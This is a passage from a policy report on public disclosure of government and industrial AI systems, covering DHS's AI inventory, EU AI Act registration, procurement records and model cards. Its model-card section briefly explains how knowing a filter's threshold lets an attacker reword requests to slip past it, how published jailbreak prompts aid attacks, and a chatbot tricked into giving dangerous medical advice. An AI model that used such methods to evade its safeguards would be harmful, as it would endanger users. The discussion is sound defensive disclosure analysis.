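DHS's January 2026 list had 51 active high-impact uses, 108 that were not high-impact, and 46 that the department first presumed were high-impact and then decided were not, according to FedScoop. Under the White House rules, officials presume that policing and biometric tools are high-impact, but an agency can overrule that presumption. The label also affects how much the public learns, because agencies have to answer the nine questions about safeguards only for high-impact uses.

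The most contested of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses for immigration officers from documents such as warrants and criminal records. DHS argues that its output isn't a principal basis for any decision, because it supplies only addresses, which officers check before deciding what to do. This is a fair point about search tools in general, since the high-impact label would soon become meaningless if it covered every program that finds a document.

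But officers decide which door to knock on largely by the address, and a wrong one sends them to the wrong household. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, cites reporting that officers use the app to map potential deportation targets in an area, and calls the defence that a human reviews the output a fallacy. Friedler makes the more technical objection that such AI is often part of a larger system that includes a human process, and it can be very hard to tell whether the software was the principal basis of the result. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all.

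The Biden administration's test, which was close to Friedler's, covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists and found that 175 of those in the old high-risk category kept an equivalent label under the new wording, while 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement tools. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. The new wording therefore changed the label for a minority of these uses, but some were in policing, where people have the most reason to want to know how AI is used.

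High-impact uses had to meet the minimum safeguards by 3 April 2026 or stop. DHS published its revised inventory months after that date. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes the changes, some of which were improvements. The department filled in most of the missing safeguard sections, moved an airport screening tool up to high-impact, and named the supplier and risks of a translation tool that ICE uses in interviews. According to its entry, the translation tool had been in operation since June 2025, a year before the public list showed it.

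Other changes removed information. Customs and Border Protection deleted the safeguards section for the downgraded identity tool for travellers. ICE moved its licence-plate reader from operation back to a pilot without giving a reason, and deleted the tool's safeguard answers. Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration, among other conditions, but DHS had earlier reported that this tool went into operation in September 2025. An entry for software that helps staff answer travellers' questions disappeared without explanation.

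None of these deletions would make sense as a security measure, because the answers had been public since January. The licence-plate answers all read "in progress", which would not have helped a criminal avoid the cameras. If ICE believed that its licence-plate reader was only a pilot, it could have explained why and left the answers in place.

The revised entry for Mobile Fortify, ICE's face-matching app, shows that a completed form can still leave out important information. ICE now answers that it has set up sufficient monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, according to EconoTimes, but the entry contains no findings from that monitoring and no error rate. ICE also states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, so the agency whose officers stop people in the street could not say how often the app is wrong.

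GAO found in February that DHS's January filing contained the required information, according to EconoTimes. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that the department and ICE had fallen short of even the administration's minimal standards. The two sides disagree partly because they were checking different things. An auditor can accept "in progress" as a complete answer to a multiple-choice question, but that answer is of little use to a lawyer for someone wrongly detained. Adding two required fields, the latest measured error rate and who measured it, would help such readers more than enforcing the present form more strictly. Publishing an overall rate, like the weapons scanner's, would help an impostor very little.

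### Registration under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists eight areas where a system can be high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, policing, border control and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 49* gives the registration rules as they stood on 27 July 2026.

The provider of an ordinary high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must register it in a public EU database before it goes on sale. Public bodies that use the system must also register their use of it, but private companies need not. The American timetable is less strict because agencies have to update their lists only once a year, so a new tool can be in use for months before it is listed.

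The EU's public entry also contains more. Under the Act's 2024 text, a provider must submit the system's purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, the countries where it is available and the instructions for use. A public body adds summaries of its assessments of how the system affects fundamental rights and data protection. The instructions are the most revealing part because they must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances in which it could endanger people. The EU would publish weaknesses of a recruitment tool that the American form does not cover.

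Police, migration, asylum and border systems, including biometric systems used in those areas, are registered in a secure section of the database instead. Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise such systems can open it. Entries there have fewer fields, which Article 49 lists by number. Comparing that list with the annexes as adopted in 2024 shows which fields are left out.

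| Who files | Fields left out of the secure section |
|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Data used and operating logic; details and copy of any certificate from an outside assessor; declaration that the system meets the law; instructions for use; optional link to more information |
| Provider that considers its system not high-risk | The legal exception it relies on; summary of its reasons |
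| Public body using the system | Summaries of the fundamental-rights and data-protection assessments |
| Provider testing a system in real conditions | Summary of the test plan |

There is good reason to keep some of these fields out. A database with the operating logic and test plans of every police AI system in Europe would attract foreign intelligence services, and they couldn't steal from it what was never entered. This argument is much weaker for the rights assessments, and weakest for a provider's reasons for considering its system not high-risk. Those reasons would rarely help anyone evade the system, and supervisors need them to notice a provider that has used a dubious argument to avoid the rules, as critics say DHS did with ELITE. Supervisors have other powers to demand documents, but they first have to suspect a problem.

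The public sees no part of these entries, and Article 49 doesn't require anyone to publish how many there are. A European version of Mobile Fortify would go into the secure section, where no journalist could learn its purpose, its maker or the state of its safeguards. Deciding by category spares police forces thousands of separate judgements, and since no entries are public, no force stands out for having listed more than the others. But it treats disclosing a system's existence as being as dangerous as disclosing its test plan. The earlier arithmetic suggests that publishing a system's purpose usually adds little harm, so the EU could publish names and purposes by default and keep the secure section for the rest.

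### Critical infrastructure in the EU

The EU database excludes high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure. Annex III defines these as safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 49 requires only that they be registered "at national level". It doesn't specify which fields a national register must contain or whether the public, other operators or only officials may read it, so a country could publish everything or nothing. It is unclear whether any country has opened such a register. Countries are under little pressure to hurry, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

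Keeping these entries national avoids a single European list of the AI that protects power stations and waterworks, which would be an attractive target for theft. But the 27 registers may all use different formats, and a flaw in one supplier's product could affect plants in ten countries whose authorities can't see one another's lists. Article 49 does not provide for sharing the registers between countries.

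The July 2026 amendments also reduced what the national registers will contain. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrows the meaning of "safety component". Its recitals explain that AI counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation does not count. The aim was to stop the high-risk class from covering more AI than the risks justify.

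Under this definition, the invented waterworks might have nothing to register. Its pump controller saves electricity, and separate equipment keeps the pumps within safe limits, so the provider could reasonably describe the controller as optimisation. The intrusion detector is probably outside the definition too, because the Act's original recitals exclude components that serve only cybersecurity. Yet if the separate equipment failed, a bad command from the pump controller could interrupt the supply to 400,000 people. Much depends on how the provider describes the system, and a provider that wants to avoid the high-risk duties has an incentive to emphasise efficiency.

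Article 49 of the Act still requires providers to register Annex III systems that they judge to pose no significant risk and so not to be high-risk, although the Commission proposed in 2025 to drop this duty. The exception for critical infrastructure mentions only high-risk systems. Read literally, the Act therefore requires a water company's supplier to enter a safety component in the public EU database if the supplier judges that it poses no significant risk, but to register it nationally, perhaps in secret, if the supplier accepts that it is high-risk. This may be an oversight, or lawmakers may have reasoned that a system without significant risk does not need to be kept secret. National authorities would do well to clarify before December 2027 where such systems should be registered.

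### Britain, Canada and France

Britain's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, applies to central government departments and some public bodies attached to them. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. Exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act, which protects interests such as national security and law enforcement.

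The British form asks for far more technical detail than the American one, including the model's name, version, architecture and performance. Critics of the American form most want it to include performance. The waterworks had good reason to withhold the version, although withholding it matters less for a chatbot on a government website. A longer form also takes more time to fill in. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by that January, almost a year after the government had made the standard compulsory. The number has risen since, but the slow start suggests that a demanding form may produce excellent entries for a few systems and none for the rest.

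Canada launched a register of more than 400 AI systems in November 2025. Officials drew much of its first version from existing records, such as published impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions. The only added harm from including these records is whatever an attacker gains from having the facts in one place.

Canada also has an older federal directive, which Sanders and Schneier prefer to anything in the American system. It requires departments to score the risk of automated systems that make administrative decisions about people, to explain the risks and benefits in detail, and to consult certain groups from the start. Sanders and Schneier would add a public comment period and require departments to answer the comments before a sensitive system goes into use. The directive does little for industrial systems, however, because a pump controller makes no administrative decisions.

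According to Sanders and Schneier, France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 requires authorities to tell people when an algorithm has automated a decision about them, let them appeal to a human, and release the algorithm on request. A traveller wrongly matched to a stranger's file would gain more from such a notice than from a public register with thousands of rows. Notifying one person also gives attackers less information than publishing to everyone, though anyone who wanted to study the system could still request the algorithm.

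All of these schemes grew out of concern over decisions that governments make about people. The American federal inventory, the British standard and Canada's federal register do not cover municipal or private waterworks, and the EU's new definition may not cover their pump controllers. To find out whether AI runs the pumps, a customer would have to look for the contract.

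## Contract and procurement records

The customer's search might well fail, because USAspending.gov, the American government's website for its own spending, covers federal agencies and not town waterworks. According to the site's guide, *About the Data* (2025), some government-owned operators don't report to it either, including the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large electricity producer, and Amtrak, the passenger railway. The customer would have to rely on whatever the utility or its town had put online.

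Many public buyers publish their purchases because open competition attracts more bidders and published prices help voters and losing bidders spot waste or a rigged result. Any information about AI systems is a by-product, and how much the records reveal depends on the stage of the purchase.

### Tenders, award notices and spending databases

A tender, or request for proposals, invites companies to bid. An award notice names the winner. A spending database collects the basic facts about many contracts in searchable form.

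| | Tender | Award notice | US spending database |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it appears | Before the buyer has the system | After the buyer has chosen a supplier | Usually within five days of the award, but after 90 days for the military |
| Supplier | No | Yes, sometimes with the losing bidders | Yes, and subcontractors paid $30,000 or more |
| Price | Sometimes a budget | Usually | Yes |
| Place of work | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, but often only the supplier's address |
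| Required functions | In detail | Briefly | In a short description |

The tender reveals the most about the system, because bidders need to know what to build. Suppose the invented water utility invited bids for its intrusion detector. A useful tender would describe the network, the equipment the detector must connect to, and perhaps the kinds of intrusion the utility can't yet detect. An attacker could read all this months before the detector was working. The award notice adds the supplier's name, so anyone who matches the two documents knows what the system should do and who is building it. The database entry contains the least detail about any one system, but it lets a reader sort thousands of contracts by buyer or supplier.

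### What American researchers learned from Chinese notices

The best evidence of what a rival can learn from procurement records comes from China. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has published many of its tenders and award notices online, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected those from 2023 and 2024.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, used keyword searches and a large language model to find 2,857 award notices that concerned AI. Language models then extracted each contract's winner, bidders and price, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. There were 1,560 winning organisations. For those with at least two contracts, the team looked up founding dates, head offices and parent companies on official websites and in business registers,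 and credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parents. This produced a list of 338 suppliers.

State-owned companies and research institutes with defence ties took 11 of the top 15 places, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010, and they won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions did. American sanctions don't cover the vast majority of these companies or of the research institutions. The names are probably the most useful part of the study for an American official who licenses exports or vets research partners.

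The 2,090 notices that gave a price add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, which is small for a military that spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The researchers had to rely on companies' own statements about ownership, and they expect that many of the apparently private companies have indirect ties to the state. The number of notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20% (the study gives 16%). McFaul and colleagues conclude that the PLA was buying much more AI, but part of the increase may have come from the PLA publishing more of its purchases.

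In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined the more than 9,000 tenders that concerned AI. They used a language model to translate each one into English and extract the main details. They then read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese, and concentrated on command, surveillance, communications, cyber operations and targeting. They didn't count the tenders by purpose, because some were too vague to classify and others had several purposes.

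Some of the tenders were very specific. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another, for a security system, listed over 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translating glasses. A third was for testing the strength of several encryption methods, including one called MISTY. Probasco and colleagues think this is probably a method that Japan's government used until 2013, and suggest that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages. The name alone is weak evidence for this, since a team testing encryption might include an old method simply for comparison.

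The broader conclusions are better supported. Many tenders were for ways to detect submarines or track satellites, which suggests that the PLA wants to counter American strengths. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. American analysts already believed much of this, so the tenders mostly gave them detail and confirmation.

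The researchers could not tell whether any tender had led to a working product, or whether soldiers were using one. A tender that asks for 97% accuracy shows only what the buyer wanted. Some terms were also ambiguous. The Chinese word for "target" can mean any object that a sensor detects, and an "algorithm" for tracking satellites may be ordinary orbital mechanics. When in doubt, the researchers usually counted a tender as relevant. In several cases they could not tell whether the PLA wanted to monitor its own staff or civilians.

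The PLA was this open because it wanted bids from commercial companies outside the traditional defence industry, which can't bid sensibly for a system that the buyer won't describe. The tenders included no major weapons systems. According to McFaul and colleagues, a company that does well in public contests may later receive invitation-only contracts. The PLA may therefore be using small public contracts to find suppliers for work that it keeps secret.

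This openness has harmed the PLA by giving a rival evidence for cutting off its supplies, rather than by helping an attacker break in. The research company WireScreen examined more than 3,800 military tenders from 2019 to 2025 and found 540 requests for specific chips, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Nearly half were for two Nvidia models that the United States restricts. In a separate set of contracts, C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in about six months (*AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). McFaul and Bresnick (2026), in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, used the military's tenders to argue for tighter export limits two days before a US House committee was due to discuss them. It isn't clear how far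 the tenders influenced Congress.

### Whether China has closed the records

Probasco and colleagues used tenders that are no longer accessible online. They don't say when or why access ended, so it could be a security measure or the routine removal of expired notices.

Newer notices were still appearing. C4ADS's contracts run to 15 January 2026, although its examples concern universities, not military units. The PLA used its procurement website in December 2025 to ask for tip-offs about irregular purchases by the air force, according to The Star's *China’s military calls for tip-offs as it targets corruption* (2025). The research group Natto Thoughts used public notices from the military procurement network to trace at least 21 penalties against cybersecurity companies between 2021 and 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement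 Bans*. California Insider's *China’s Reverse Firewall* reports that several Chinese ministries' websites block foreign visitors, but it doesn't mention procurement sites. The evidence suggests that old military tenders have disappeared, but there is no sign of a general ban on new ones.

CSET has copies of the old tenders, but their removal made its work harder to check. Probasco and colleagues quote the tenders without citing them, so a sceptical reader has to ask them for the source. The removal may also hinder the PLA's campaign against corruption, since a company that suspects a rigged contest would want to compare it with earlier contests.

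### The 90-day delay

Under the Pentagon's procurement guidance, *PGI 204.604 Responsibilities*, the United States withholds military contract reports from the public and other agencies until 90 days after signing, "in order to minimize risk to military operations". The guidance gives no example, but a sudden order for tents and interpreters could reveal a deployment before it begins, and that information may no longer be sensitive three months later. The delay also covers the Army Corps of Engineers, whose dams and flood defences usually have little to do with military operations.

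Ninety days is a short time in the life of an AI system. If the water utility waited that long to publish its supplier's name, it would avoid a one-time harm of about $500 and lose about $1,500 of public value, based on the invented figures used earlier.

The Pentagon also announces awards above $9 million on the day it makes them, according to Sachin Subramanian, chief executive of Sweetspot. The delay therefore mainly hides smaller contracts. Judging by the Chinese tenders, these are the contracts that can reveal to a rival where a military is experimenting. Reporters are also least likely to hear about them in another way.

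A transparency law required the Pentagon to report complete spending data, but for the first three months of 2017 it had certified contract awards for only one day, 1 January. The DoD Inspector General's *DoD Compliance With the Digital Accountability and Transparency Act of 2014* (2017) attributed the gap partly to the department's delay in releasing contract data, and recommended working with OMB and the Treasury to address it. The department agreed only in part. It replied that the delay was more than ten years old and that both offices knew about it, and it offered to have the new spending website mention it. As the auditor summarised it, the reply relied on long-standing practice and gave no example of an operation that the delay had protected.

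On 24 February 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's procurement systems, closed the public search tool that had applied the delay and moved the search to SAM.gov, according to *Contract Awards in SAM.gov*. The Defense Department also rewrote its contract-reporting guidance that month, in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 4* (2026). The delay still applies on SAM.gov, where only Defense Department users can see the department's awards from the previous 90 days, according to the site's help page, *Contract Award Data*.

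Readers now need an account even to search. This does little to stop a foreign intelligence service, which can register under a false name, and it may deter citizens who only want to look something up.

### Vague entries and plain errors

A reader who finds the right entry may still learn little from it. The description should be a short summary in plain English, but according to USAspending's guide, some agencies enter administrative codes or nothing meaningful. The Pentagon's inspector general also found that at least 42 of 57 sampled contract awards listed the contractor's own address instead of the place of work, because staff were instructed to use that address when they didn't know the actual location.

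A rival looking for the building where an AI system runs might therefore find only the supplier's head office. So might a member of Congress trying to see what the military was buying in their district, which is one of the main uses of the location data. Outsiders can't tell whether an official left an entry vague on purpose or through carelessness. A security officer who relies on vague entries for protection can't be sure that the next clerk will leave them vague.

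The supplier's name may not show who made the AI either, because the main contractor can buy the model from another company. Contractors have to report their larger subcontracts, but according to USAspending's guide, these reports can be duplicated, late or missing.

GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2025) examined how agencies check their contract data, which covered about $755 billion in fiscal year 2024. Only 36 of 70 agencies confirmed that they had completed the required quality report for 2023, but the other 34 accounted for only about 0.26% of the money. The reports themselves are a bigger concern, because GAO found that those from the 24 main agencies did not meet all of the requirements and that 19 were late.

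The same 24 agencies had certified that their data for 2017 to 2022 was on average 97.68% accurate across 25 important fields. If each field were wrong 2.32% of the time, independently of the others, about 44% of records would still contain at least one error. The true share is probably lower, since errors tend to cluster in the same records, but it could still be large. The law that required inspectors general to check the data expired in 2021, so they no longer have to repeat the kind of audit that found the wrong addresses. GAO has suggested that Congress consider extending the requirement.

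Errors in procurement records hide contracts from both the public and rivals, but they probably hinder the public more. A local newspaper usually can't check a doubtful entry against intercepted messages or a source inside the company, as an intelligence service can.

### Contracts missing from the usual databases

The public search shows only unclassified contracts, so it doesn't reveal that a classified contract exists, what its price is or whether anyone else could bid. Classification hides more from attackers than any other protection, but it also prevents the most scrutiny. A supplier could win five classified contracts in a row without competition, and no outsider would notice. Totals based on public records are also too low when they leave out classified contracts. McFaul and colleagues say that their figures almost certainly understate China's purchases for this reason, and a public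 total of the Pentagon's AI contracts would have the same problem.

A milder alternative is for the buyer to release the contract with the sensitive passages blacked out, often in answer to a freedom-of-information request. The water utility could black out the product version and the description of how the supplier connects to the plant. Customers would still see the supplier, the price and the length of the contract. They could also ask why passages were missing, which they can't do with a contract they have never heard of. The supplier may also want its prices and performance guarantees blacked out as trade secrets, but those passages help an attacker very little, and a neighbouring utility needs them to judge whether the system is worth buying.

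The Pentagon also buys AI through agreements called "other transactions", which fall outside the main federal purchasing regulations. These agreements aren't necessarily secret, but they can be harder to find. Journalist Jack Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* reports that USAspending.gov omits them and that only the older procurement database listed them, including one worth up to $22 billion for Microsoft's augmented-reality goggles for the Army. The government briefly shut off anonymous access to that database in January 2025, according to Poulson's *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access* (2025). The records are now on SAM.gov, with the same login requirement and 90-day delay as other military contracts. Anyone who totals the Pentagon's AI spending from USAspending.gov alone could miss a type of agreement that, according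 to Poulson, the Pentagon uses heavily for AI.

### Reconstructing a Project Maven contract

A reader can piece together many details of two older contracts connected with Project Maven, from which the Maven Smart System grew. Both went to ECS Federal, a technology staffing company. The larger, worth $142 million, was for drone and satellite surveillance work under the codename Pavement. The other, worth $52.25 million, involved collecting public and commercially available data on an Army network. Their reference numbers, which follow a standard format, also show the buying office and the fiscal year, which was 2020 for the larger contract and 2019 for the other.

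A reader could work out from this that one contractor had received nearly $200 million of related work, roughly when it began and which office had arranged it. Combining the two records, an example of the mosaic effect, also suggests but doesn't prove that the Pentagon wanted to analyse surveillance images alongside public data. The facts Poulson reports don't include which models the system used, where they ran or how often they were wrong. The contractor's name is probably the most useful of these facts to an attacker, who could approach its staff as the Binance thieves approached that company's engineers. Voters could also see the size of a programme that the Pentagon doesn't have to list in any AI inventory.

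About three years after Poulson first wrote about the contracts, records of them disappeared from the public databases without announcement. Ten days after Poulson asked about the disappearance, a defence official cited two provisions of the purchasing rules. The first lists eleven kinds of contract action that agencies can leave out, including any whose publication would compromise national security. The second exempts agencies that the rules don't cover, such as the CIA. The official would not say which agency the second provision referred to, or whether the security grounds in the first applied.

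Deleting the records protected very little, because the research group Tech Inquiry had kept copies. The deletion also drew attention to contracts that few people had noticed, and new readers could no longer find them through an ordinary search. If the descriptions had become sensitive, the Pentagon could have redacted them and left the supplier and price public.

Deletion may be even less effective on the new site. GSA says its new data feed will include deleted contracts, and the feed's instructions, GSA's *Contract Awards*, give a query for finding them. It is unclear whether that query returns contracts that agencies deleted for security reasons. If it does, both rivals and journalists could use it to list the contracts that the Pentagon tried to withdraw.

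## Model cards, system cards and technical documentation

A contract names the supplier of an AI system but rarely shows how well the system works or when it fails. Readers have to look for that in the technical documentation, which the developer, supplier and operator each write for a different audience.

The developer of a general-purpose model writes a model card or system card for the public, but may not know that a water utility's billing chatbot, for example, runs on the model. Developers also publish little about where their models are used. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on transparency. The average score was 47% for disclosure about risks, 31% for safeguards and 15% for the models' effects once other people use them.

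The supplier's documentation for the pump controller tells the operator which version is installed, which sensor readings the model needs, when its output is unreliable and how to switch it off. The operator then describes the system on its own site, including who watches it and what happens when it fails. Only the operator can write this description, because the same controller is much safer behind the utility's separate pump limits than in a plant without them.

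### Which details help an attacker

The developer of a general model usually announces each version, so naming the version in a model card reveals nothing new. Only information about which version a particular plant has installed is sensitive.

Thresholds also vary in how much they help an attacker. A chatbot's filter may give each request a suspicion score and block anything above 0.8. An attacker who knows that figure and has a copy of the filter can reword a request until it scores 0.79, but without a copy the figure is almost useless. An attacker needs no copy to exploit the threshold of a simple intrusion alarm. If the alarm goes off when a computer sends out more than 50 megabytes in an hour, an intruder who knows this can send 40.

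Testers use test prompts to try to get past a model's safeguards. If a successful prompt is published before the developer fixes the weakness, others can use it to attack the model. Publishing the prompts also spoils the test, since a developer can train the next model to refuse those exact requests without making it any safer against others.

A list of known failures can be the most useful part of a model's documentation. Suppose testers tried five kinds of intrusion on the utility's detector, 20 times each, and it caught 80 of the 100 attempts. It may have missed four attempts of each kind, or all 20 of one kind. If the utility publishes only the total, an attacker who picks a kind at random has a 20% chance of getting past the detector in either case. If it publishes the breakdown and the detector misses every intrusion of one kind, the attacker can choose that kind and the chance rises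 to 100%. The regulator needs the breakdown because the total doesn't show whether the detector misses some intrusions of every kind or all intrusions of one kind.

Voters and customers can learn most of what they need from other parts of the documents. If they know the system's purpose, they can object when the utility uses it for something else. They can judge whether a good result means anything from the test design, including who ran the tests, how many attempts they made and what would have counted as a failure. The description of human oversight shows who could have stepped in. An intruder gains little from knowing that an operator can return the pumps to manual control, but would benefit from knowing how many staff work the night shift.

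The utility could therefore divide its documentation as follows.

| Part | Publish | Restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | All of it | Nothing |
| Version | That somebody checks for updates | The version installed |
| Test design | Who tested, how many attempts, the pass mark | The inputs used |
| Results | Overall detection and false-alarm rates | Rates for each kind of intrusion |
| Filters and alarms | That they exist and who can change them | Their thresholds |
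| Known failures | The general type, and what staff do about it | The conditions that trigger an unrepaired failure |
| Human oversight | Who can override the AI, and how quickly | Names and shift patterns |
| Fail-safe | What it protects, and test results on a fixed delay | Settings, wiring and unrepaired faults |

### Two proposals with the same dividing line

In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose a similar split for AI in general. They work for the software company Red Hat, and their argument comes from open-source software. Early critics feared that publishing code would help attackers, but outsiders found more of the flaws and developers fixed them faster. They conclude that companies should publish a system's design, evaluation methods, governance and main hazards, but that only trusted people should see red-team prompts (the test prompts described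 above), filter thresholds and instructions for bypassing the safeguards.

The proposed Hazard-Aware System Card changes with each new version of the system. It covers the system's parts and how data moves between them, the models used and their versions, the hazards found in testing and the safeguards against each. It also lists the hazards the maker has fixed. Each hazard has a number, such as ASH-2025-0023, modelled on the CVE numbers that identify software flaws, so that two companies could tell whether they were discussing the same problem. No central body issues such numbers yet, so under the proposal each company could assign its own, though the paper notes that this could cause overlaps and confusion.

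The paper's worked example shows how hard it is to disclose a hazard without explaining how to exploit it. Users of an imaginary health chatbot get dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The company makes a filter more sensitive, adds an instruction to the chatbot and publishes a new card that describes the trick and both changes. Publishing these details is sensible if the fix works, but if it only makes the trick harder, attackers can learn from the card where to keep trying.

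The proposal is also inconsistent about thresholds. It lists them among the details to restrict, yet it would have software fill in the card from sources that include the filters' thresholds. It also suggests letting outside programs download cards from public addresses. A company that did all of this would have to remove the restricted fields before publishing the cards.

Bommasani and colleagues claim that general details about the risks of foundation models, the large models other companies build products on, can be public without undermining security. They think this is especially true of risks that have already appeared in other models. They think researchers should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, giving advance notice to those who can fix them. They also believe the industry is still so immature that companies can become more open without giving up any security.

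They support this mostly by analogy with computer security, not by experiment. The image-classifier results fit the claim, since announcing a defence worsened the defender's performance by at most about one percentage point, but these results cover only one kind of general detail.

### The pump controller as a test

The distinction between general and specific risks works well for a chatbot. Thousands of people have tricked chatbots into ignoring their instructions, so a card that mentions this weakness doesn't help anyone attack a particular chatbot. The equivalent statement for the waterworks, that false sensor readings can mislead the pump controller, would be just as harmless.

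But one more sentence of detail can reveal a weakness specific to one plant. Suppose the supplier's tests show that the controller chooses bad settings when demand rises quickly while the hill reservoir is low. Reporting this discloses no prompt, threshold or recipe, and an editor following *Blueprints of Trust* might well count it as a high-level hazard. However, someone who knows the town could time an attack for a hot evening in a dry month. For a system with one operator, a better rule is that the utility can publish a sentence if it would be true of most pump controllers.

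Publishing a system's design is harder to justify. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want cards to include diagrams of how a system's parts interact. They also argue for documenting the parts around the model, such as its databases and connections, because this "reveals the attack surface and data flows". Auditors and intruders both need that information, and CISA's joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), tells operators to guard their network and logic diagrams.

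A utility can serve both public disclosure and security to some extent by publishing a four-box diagram of the sensors, the model, the separate limits and the pumps. Customers could see that a bad command has to pass a check the AI can't alter. The utility would keep the diagram with equipment names and network addresses inside the plant.

When a system has only one operator, few outsiders could help to repair it, so openness brings less benefit. But disclosure is easier to time, because the supplier can wait to publish the hazard until the operator has installed a fix. If 200 plants used the same controller, some would update months late, and attackers could use a public list of fixed hazards against them. The supplier would then have to choose between warning everyone publicly and contacting 200 customers one by one.

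### What operators should demand from suppliers

Much of the restricted column in the table is information that the utility itself may not have. The joint guidance advises operators to demand it, preferably in the contract, before they install anything. CISA and its partners want suppliers not only to disclose where their AI models run and to warn operators of improper advice, but also to:

- give explicit details of every AI feature in the product
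- provide a list of its software components, and explain where its AI models come from
- accept a written policy on where the operator's data goes and whether the supplier may train on it
- state whether the product can work on site, without a constant connection to the internet or the supplier
- let the operator turn AI features on and off

The warning about improper advice fills a gap in ordinary security practice. Suppliers of industrial equipment usually have a procedure for announcing software vulnerabilities, but a pump controller that recommends a dangerous setting during a drought may have no such vulnerability, because the program can work as written while the model is wrong.

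The policy on data matters for secrecy as well as privacy. The guidance warns that a model trained on pressure and flow readings may retain some of that information for much longer than the day that the readings seem useful. If the supplier trains a model on the utility's readings and sells it to other plants, that model could expose the utility's operating patterns, however carefully the utility edits its own documents.

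Under the guidance, operators should also understand when their AI fails and compare its false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose the utility's detector examines 50,000 connections a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, which produces five false alarms a day, or 1,825 a year. If there is one real intrusion a year and the detector catches it, only one alarm in 1,826 is real. The supplier could truthfully advertise that the detector judges 99.99% of harmless connections correctly, but the staff would still learn to ignore its alarms.

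The operator's own description should therefore include the number of alarms per shift, what staff do with them, and the guidance's points on fail-safes. These include the performance level at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control, and the steps for bypassing the AI. The utility can tell the public that such a level exists and how often staff practise the switch. The exact level belongs in the restricted version, because an attacker could use it to force the plant off its AI or to stay just short of triggering the switch.

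All of this is voluntary, and the guidance doesn't solve the problem that a small utility can't easily dictate terms to a large supplier. Utilities could buy jointly, or a regulator could write standard clauses that every supplier has to accept. The demands also concern only what the operator learns, so meeting all of them would add nothing to the public record.

### Component lists for AI systems

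A software bill of materials lists the parts that make up a program. Most programs contain code from dozens of outside sources, and the list gives each part's name, maker and version, and shows which parts depend on which others. When somebody announces a flaw in a part, the operator searches its lists for the affected versions. Without a list, the operator has to ask every supplier and wait for the answers.

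For AI, the list can also include the models and data. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose linking each system card to a list of the system's models, their versions and the history of their training data. Makers can also attach a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the contents, to each dataset. If anyone alters the data, recalculating the hash gives a different code.

There was little agreement on these additions when the joint guidance appeared. According to CISA, the minimum contents of a list are the same for AI as for any other software, and a G7 working group had only discussed possible extra elements. An operator that asks for the minimum might therefore receive a complete list of code libraries and learn nothing about the training data. The contract should require the list to include the base model and the data sources.

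Component lists also work less well for models than for code. A software flaw affects particular versions, so an operator can get a fairly clear answer by searching its lists. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that a jailbreak, an input that defeats a model's safeguards, often works on models from other developers too. An operator could search its lists for the model named in a warning, find nothing and still be exposed.

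An attacker could run the same search as the operator. A product's component list is fairly harmless when nobody knows which plants have installed that version. But a list for a named plant combines the supplier, the product and the exact versions, and the earlier estimates suggested that the utility should not publish these together. The utility should keep its list private and tell the public that it has one and when staff last checked it.

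### What the law allows developers to remove

Three sets of rules now cover redactions in developers' safety documents. Two of them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, regulate frontier models, which they define as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of their requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. A system card can serve as that report.

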